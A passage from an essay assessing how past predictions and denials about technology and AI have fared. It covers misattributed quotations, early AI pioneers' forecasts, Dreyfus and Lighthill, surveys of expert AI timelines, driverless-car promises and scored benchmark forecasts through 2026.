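One right out of five is 20%, but with so few forecasts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%, even if the five were a random sample. They are not, because the Ledger is designed to log "the loudest public predictions about AI". The five also had the earliest deadlines on the list, so the first results come from the forecasters who expected change soonest. The final success rate will be between 9%, if none of the six open forecasts come true, and 64%, if all of them do.

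Choosing loud predictions leaves out the quieter people who disagreed with them. For example, the correct forecast about the Olympiad comes from a bet between two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. The Ledger lists Yudkowsky's side as a hit but has no entry for Christiano, who bet against it.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Both collections count this as a failed prediction because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown. That growth is a good test of his advice, but it doesn't show whether the software became more accurate than radiologists, which is what he predicted.

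Neither collection shows how often promises about AI fail, because neither started from a full set of promises. They show even less about denials. The Archive collects predicted dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and the closest the Ledger comes to a denial is a forecast by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that human-level AI is a decade away, which is still open. By contrast, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades every forecast it makes. It was fully right on 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, or 48%, though these forecasts cover only the next year and so may have been easier to get right.

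### Denials that nobody made

Several of the most famous failed predictions were not real predictions, although the memory formula assumes that every remembered failure was one. Bott (2005), in *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes*, reports that Kevin Maney, a biographer of IBM's Thomas Watson, checked about half a dozen popular quotations from technology leaders and found that only one was genuine.

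The best-known prediction is probably the one attributed to Thomas Watson, who as chairman of IBM in 1943 supposedly said that there was a world market for "maybe five computers". The IEEE Computer Society calls the line "probably apocryphal". According to the quotation researcher Fred Shapiro in *Our Daily Bleg*, IBM traces the story to a stockholders' meeting in April 1953. Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., said there that IBM had taken the plans for one machine, the 701, to about 20 possible customers, expecting to sell five, and got orders for 18. If IBM is right, people turned the son's account of unexpectedly high demand into a prediction of very little demand, which they attributed to his father and dated ten years earlier.

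A similar remark has a better source but is less well known than the one attributed to Watson. In 1951 the British mathematician Douglas Hartree told an acquaintance that three computers then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. He was wrong, and according to *Three digital computers*, he told the story at his own expense for the rest of his life.

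The line "Everything that can be invented has been invented" supposedly comes from Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office in 1899. Samuel Sass traced the story in *A Patently False Patent Myth* (1989). In 1843 an earlier patent commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, wrote that progress "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Ellsworth was marvelling at the number of new patents, and in the same report he listed fields where he expected more. In 1981 Chris Morgan and David Langford's *Facts and Fallacies* attributed the "everything that can be invented" line to an unnamed patent director in 1899, without giving a source. Three years later, Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky's *The Experts Speak* added Duell's name and cited Morgan and Langford. In 1985 the TRW Corporation ran the quotation in full-page magazine advertisements. When Sass asked TRW for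 the original source, the company referred him to the two books.

Duell's actual report for 1899 shows that he expected many more inventions. He noted that yearly patents had risen from 435 in 1837 to 25,527, and he asked Congress to help improve the patent system. O'Toole (2023) writes in *Anecdote Origin* that many researchers have examined the legend and none has found significant evidence for it. The words may come from a joke in an 1899 edition of the comic magazine *Punch*. In the joke, set in the coming century, a boy explains that nobody needs a clerk to examine patents because everything that can be invented has been.

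*Facts and Fallacies* is also the earliest book in which Shapiro could find the five-computers prediction attributed to Watson. One unsourced collection may be the origin of two of the best-known mistaken dismissals of new technology. The Notre Dame list cites four sources, all of them other lists.

Bill Gates's case is less clear. He supposedly said in 1981 that 640 kilobytes of memory, the limit on early IBM personal computers, "ought to be enough for anybody". Shapiro (2010), in *Quote*, and his colleague Garson O'Toole found three earlier versions in the magazine InfoWorld:

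- In 1985, it quoted Gates as saying "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory".
- In 1988, a writer reported that Gates "once said 640K of memory was more than anyone needed".
- In 1990, a history of the industry gave the line as "640K ought to be enough for anyone".

Each version of the 640K story makes an account of what Microsoft's engineers had assumed sound more like a decree. Gates denies the quotation, and ABC News' *The Quotable Bill Gates* (2008) has him answering, "I've said some stupid things and some wrong things, but not that." However, *Did Bill Gates say 640K ought to be enough for everyone* quotes a recorded 1989 talk in which he said that in 1981 he had felt he was providing "enough freedom for 10 years". A commenter on Imran On Tech (2007) thinks this undermines his denial. More likely, he never said the famous sentence but did believe that 640K would be enough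 for ten years, which turned out wrong.

Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, did say in 1977 that nobody would want a computer in their home. But a message on the Unix Heritage Society (TUHS) mailing list quotes his later explanation that he meant computers running the house, not personal computers. He gave that explanation after home computers had become popular, so it deserves some suspicion.

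Careful people repeat these quotations too. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) introduces a section on how predictions go wrong with the Watson and Olsen quotations. Gordon Bell and Jim Gray were distinguished computer scientists, and Bell had run research and development at Olsen's company. In their version, which differs from the usual one, Watson supposedly said that the country needed only five computers. *Who said that?*, a slide from a 2003 USENIX research conference, presents the Watson, Gates and Duell quotations as genuine. Quartz opens its article by stating as fact that Watson made his prediction, but later calls the quotation disputed.

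### Hindsight

Even an accurately quoted prediction looks worse once we know what happened. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to believe, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their estimates. If students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

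Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 that he had once expected to wait fifty years for human flight. Hindsight bias would have pushed him towards remembering more confidence than he had, so his admission is fairly convincing evidence that flight looked doubtful in 1901, even to someone working on it.

Hindsight also makes it hard to tell a foolish denial from a sensible one that was unlucky. Denrell thinks the people who considered Elvis Presley and the Beatles unlikely to succeed were probably being sensible, given what they knew, but others brought up their predictions once the musicians were famous. Someone who gives each of twenty unknown bands a 95% chance of failing should expect to be wrong about one, and people will ask about that prediction rather than the nineteen correct ones.

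### People who were right about something big

People also remember forecasters for a single correct prediction, especially one nobody else made. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Christina Fang of New York University argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme events are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a few signals predict them often and are sometimes right.

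Suppose five of the next 100 quarters will bring an economic shock. A careful forecaster predicts one shock, correctly, and misses the other four. A reckless one predicts shocks in 40 quarters picked at random. On average he catches two of the five, twice as many as the careful forecaster, but he is wrong about 41 quarters instead of four.

Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. The analyst with the most correct predictions of extreme outcomes, six in all, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also describes Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate forecaster in the last period of the data because he predicted high inflation when most economists expected it to be low. Sohn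 credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

A critic on the markets blog Daily Speculations objects that three years is very little data and that the study uses an odd measure. Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and the correlation between predicting such outcomes and average error was 0.53. The critic thinks chance alone would produce a similar correlation, since people who often stray far from the average will usually have larger errors. The complaint is fair as a criticism of the strength of the evidence, but it is close to Denrell and Fang's own explanation of why bold forecasters do badly.

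The study covers quarterly economic figures, and forecasts of inventions may be different. A physicist who foresees a new reaction may know something that others don't, whereas economists all see much the same data. Still, one correct prediction of a surprising technology is weak evidence that the same person will be right about the next one. We would need to see their other forecasts, including the ones nobody quotes, to judge how reliable they are.

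## What was promised and denied about AI from 1956 to 2021

Most histories date the start of artificial intelligence to a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. By 1973, the field's founders and critics had made most of the early promises and denials that people still quote, often about the same few programs.

### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that four things would happen within ten years:

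- A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

Herbert Simon read the paper to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts, which show that Simon and Allen Newell were extrapolating from recent progress. Programs could already find proofs in logic, play a fair game of checkers and compose music in the style of Palestrina, but Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few".

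None of the four predictions had clearly come true by 1967. The chess prediction took forty years instead of ten, until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A stronger candidate is the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which AFP reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026, almost 59 years after the deadline. The predictions about music and psychology are too vague to date.

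In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. He was presumably not judging them by their dates, since even Mullins's 30% allowance would have extended the chess deadline only to 1970.

### Were the pioneers as overconfident as the legend?

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy and read them in context. He concluded that some of the founders did expect human-level AI within a couple of decades, but that people exaggerate several of the best-known quotations.

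Mind Matters includes in its history of failed AI prophecies a 1970 forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Brad Darrach attributed the forecast to Marvin Minsky of MIT in a *Life* magazine article. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. A researcher who had spent time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, who expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. But the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so we don't know what he believed in 1970.

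Even without the disputed quotation, Minsky would have earned his reputation for overconfidence. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is at most thirty years, that forecast had failed by 1997.

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. This defence is weak, because Simon was explaining which jobs people would keep for economic reasons. He made the technical claim separately, without that qualification, and it had proved wrong by 1980.

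In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

Other scientists were much more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop, but in 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

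Most early papers on AI gave no dates. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write down their expectations. If so, the surviving forecasts make the field look more confident than it was.

The optimism also didn't last. Muehlhauser puts its peak between 1956 and 1973, and he thinks the second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow problems. The largest collection of AI forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. So the claim that AI researchers have continually promised human-level machines since the 1950s is probably wrong about those two decades.

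### What Dreyfus denied

The most substantial early critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom the RAND Corporation had hired as a consultant. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) checked Simon and Newell's predictions two years before they were due and found that no chess program could play even at amateur level. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's own program in 35 moves. Another researcher, Herbert Gelernter, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

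Dreyfus saw the same pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

He thought digital computers were limited by their need for explicit facts and rules. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past performance, but a recent fight between the jockey and the owner may also matter. A computer can't check every fact that might matter, because the list never ends, and if it ignores some of them it will sometimes miss the decisive one. A rule for picking out the relevant facts doesn't solve the problem, because the computer then needs another rule for when to apply the first.

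Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, such as tic-tac-toe, but could make only a little progress on complex formal problems, such as chess. He called everyday activities that depend on context, such as understanding ordinary language or recognising distorted patterns, "totally intractable".

Dreyfus's claims did not all turn out the same way. He described the programs of 1965 accurately, and his warning that their methods would stall was sound. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) called further significant progress "extremely unlikely", and the hand-written rules of that period never produced general intelligence.

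Dreyfus was wrong about chess, though he had hedged. In 1965 he wrote that only experiments could show how far faster machines and better programs would get, but that the limit might be near. In 1967 a program written at MIT beat him. In 1972 he still classed chess as possible in principle but intractable in practice. Deep Blue proved him wrong 25 years later by searching enormous numbers of positions.

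He flatly denied that any digital computer could handle the everyday activities. In 1965 he wrote that progress there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. He was wrong, because today's language models run on digital computers and can hold conversations, translate in context and answer riddles.

Dreyfus quoted Shannon's idea of a computer whose components work in groups, with no single component having a simple, describable function. This fairly describes the neural networks behind today's models, but those networks run on digital chips. Like Rutherford, Dreyfus used good evidence against a method to rule out a result.

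Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus more kindly. He thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the day. Dreyfus's 1972 book partly supports this reading, since he says in it that he is concerned only with the current attempt to program a fully formed adult intelligence. He left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn, and he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, from parts sufficiently like our own. But he also wrote that reproducing everyday adult behaviour directly with discrete techniques was "impossible in principle", which is hard to explain as loose wording.

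Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) also examined Dreyfus's criticism in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and Muehlhauser counts them among those who think Dreyfus was right on many points. When Dreyfus made the criticism, AI researchers mostly ignored or attacked him. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could, which was a correct objection to Dreyfus's outright denial.

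### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British body that funded scientific research. He found that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and he blamed the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step. The report helped persuade the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

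Most of this was a reasonable assessment of past results. Lighthill came closer to an impossibility claim in a televised debate the same year, when he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage.

| Claim | Ground | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | Recent progress in programming | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI will be substantially solved | Programs that played games and handled simple language | A generation | Failed |
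| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can't handle everyday language | The relevant facts are endless | None | Failed after more than fifty years |
| Dreyfus, 1972: further significant progress is extremely unlikely | Stalled programs and philosophical argument | None | Right about the methods of the day, wrong about AI |
| Lighthill, 1973: the general-purpose robot is a mirage | Combinatorial explosion | None | Still open |

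Someone who believed AI's critics in 1973 would have done better over the next several decades than someone who believed the promises, partly because only the promises came with dates.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to replace these anecdotes with data in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

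The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but more than a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. These included 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). Armstrong's method may have created part of this cluster. He had to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" gave a range or a deadline, and taking the midpoint of a range turns "within forty years" into a forecast of twenty years.

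Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these had about the same time horizons as the rest. They took this as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. This evidence is weak, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excludes nearly all the long-range ones.

Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. It was a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. The column they had used apparently recorded whether the prediction *relied* on expert authority, so people such as Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was mistaken, and Armstrong produced new figures:

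| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though the numbers are small. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years. Working on AGI may make people optimistic, or optimists may be more likely to choose the work. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

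The data did not support the *Maes-Garreau law*, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, when it might still save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that date to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen that close.

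We can't treat the database as a complete list. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version with 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s (18), and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). The people who collected the forecasts had ties to the same circles, so people with other contacts might have found quite different dates.

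### How many experts said "never"?

Surveys can record doubts that people would not have bothered to publish. The earliest one Muehlhauser found dates from 1972, and Donald Michie published its results in 1973. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human level. Some 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Two years before the survey, *Life* had reported that AI researchers commonly said "give us 15 years".

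The 27% were wrong by 1992. The deadline for the 32% passed in 2022, just as language models were becoming good enough for people to argue about whether they qualified. The published results don't separate out those who thought it would never happen, so the 42% may include some of them.

Outright denial was much more common in an informal poll at a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. Of the respondents, 41% said it would take more than 50 years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen.

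In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 experts when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. About 4% answered "never", and about 16% did when asked about a 90% chance. The fall from 41% in the earlier survey to 4% does not show that experts had changed their minds, because the earlier survey asked about simulating every aspect of intelligence, which is much harder than doing most jobs. Some of the later respondents also came from AGI conferences, which are unlikely to attract people who think AGI is impossible.

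*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the largest survey of this period. In 2016, Grace and colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) replied. They gave probabilities and dates, and the published results don't show how many would have said "never". On average, they gave a 10% chance that within nine years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance that this would happen within 45 years. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

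Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The average forecast reached a 50% chance at 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. But a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later. The change of wording moved the forecast by 77 years, far more than the difference between most of the groups anyone has compared.

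### Checking the 2016 milestones

The same researchers also predicted dates for 32 narrower milestones, and many of those dates have now passed. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded all 32 in about 2023 and found that AI had reached 11. He thought the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling", because six milestones had come earlier than they expected and six had come later or were overdue.

His verdict depends on how he summarised their answers. For example, he says the experts expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year it did, but Grace and colleagues published 2026 as the date. He seems to have used the median answer, while they averaged probability curves fitted to each person's answers. By the published dates, nearly all of the 11 milestones AI had reached came early, and only three or four others were overdue, so the experts look somewhat too pessimistic.

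| Milestone | Published date | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
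| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2060 | 2026, at least in part |

The largest errors so far are in mathematics. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. The research milestone also required AI to think up the theorems and to do this routinely, so it is debatable whether AI has fully reached it. But the disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis that AFP reported in 2026 far exceed the milestone's standard for proofs, and the two companies announced them more than thirty years before the date the experts had predicted.

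Alexander suspects that the respondents gave short waits for tasks that sounded easy and waits of about fifty years for tasks that sounded hard, whatever the year, rather than really forecasting. He thinks they were lucky in 2016, and a repeat of the survey in 2022 went much worse.

### Driverless cars

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules. By 2010 Google was testing self-driving cars on Californian roads, and carmakers and technology companies soon began to promise dates for their arrival.

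| Promise | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson of Google: his team would make sure his eldest son never needed a driving licence | 2015 | About 2019 | Failed |
| Elon Musk: Tesla would achieve full autonomy in about two years | 2015 | 2017 | Failed |
| Ford: a car with no steering wheel in a commercial ride service | 2016 | 2021 | Failed |
| John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars | 2016 | 2021 | Failed |
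| Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Failed |

These five predictions are famous partly because they failed, but they show how far off some of the best-informed people were. Urmson ran Google's self-driving project, and Ford was investing heavily in Argo AI, which developed Ford's self-driving system until it closed in 2022.

The technology did arrive, but on a smaller scale. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. A 2015 forecast simply that driverless taxis would exist by 2020 would have been right. As of 2026, Waymo sells rides in several American cities, but most people still drive their own cars, and teenagers still need a licence to drive.

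The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious than the companies, and expected that by 2027 AI would drive trucks as well as people do. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one at the wheel, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

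## How scored forecasts of AI have done since 2022

Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasters' dates and probabilities for narrow questions about AI and then published how accurate they were. Many of the questions are about *benchmarks*, the standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. Benchmark scores are hard to dispute and are usually available within a year or two, so these forecasts avoid much of the vagueness that Muehlhauser found in older ones.

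Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one of the first sets of scored AI forecasts from forecasters on the platform Hypermind. In 2021, they expected the best AI model to solve about 13% of MATH, a collection of school competition problems, by June 2022. The best model solved about 50%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt recalls that he and the experts he spoke to had also underestimated progress.

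He then registered his own forecasts for the following year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his probabilities and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, matched the results best. Hypermind's *superforecasters*, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

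### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on what actually happened in four tests of AI:

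| Test | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any one of these results could have been bad luck, but AI beat expectations in all four.

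The same people underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI and further off on climate.

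Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant could not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but it probably made the superforecasters too cautious about AI.

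Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked much better than relying on one person, though even the median did not beat extending the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025

A different crowd did better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people filled in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, predicting where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that analyses trends in AI, helped to write up the results:

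| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
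| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but later revised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which left the median forecast nearly 13 points too low. Forecasters had some help from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% just as the survey was going out. The organisers updated the starting figures several weeks later, after some forecasters had already reasoned from the old ones.

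Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion by December. The median forecaster expected revenue to multiply by 3.4. Applied to the later figure, that gives

3.4 × $6.4 billion ≈ $22 billion

which would have removed about two-fifths of the error. The rest came from growth that hardly anyone expected.

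Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many respondents had doubted that a model could help a beginner make such weapons.

Most of these people heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were more bullish about AI than almost anyone, which is a likely reason for their better results. Within the group, though, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. A forecaster can expect test scores to soar and still doubt that high scores will quickly lead to machines that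 can do everything.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and researchers at policy institutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

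Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and compared its forecasts with events a year later. The outcomes below come mostly from his article *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

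| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most of the panel) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most of the panel) | 5.7% |
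| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five forecasts were too low, but this was almost inevitable because four of them were for 2026 and Todd compared them before the year had ended. A forecast of 14% for 2026 is proved too low as soon as a model scores 33%, but a forecast of 60% can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

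This doesn't explain the size of the errors. The best score on a fixed test can't fall, so Todd's FrontierMath forecast will still be at least 62 points too low at the end of December. The programming result is weaker evidence because the set had only 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The previous best models had solved one each. A model that solves five of 15 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Still, the median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030.

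### Researchers and the mathematics problems

AI Impacts has repeated its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers several times. It heard from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, when the response rate was 15% (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

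Nobody can score those dates yet, but a 2022 forecast that made proper use of what researchers knew would seldom have shifted by 13 years after one year of news. The date by which machines could fully automate every occupation also moved, from 2164 to 2116. That was still 69 years after the date for all tasks, a strange gap much like the one in 2016.

The worst miss so far was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. Other forecasters expected it sooner, but hardly any of them expected it soon:

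| Forecaster | When asked | Forecast for a Millennium Prize problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | July 2025 | Expected AI to reach this level soon |
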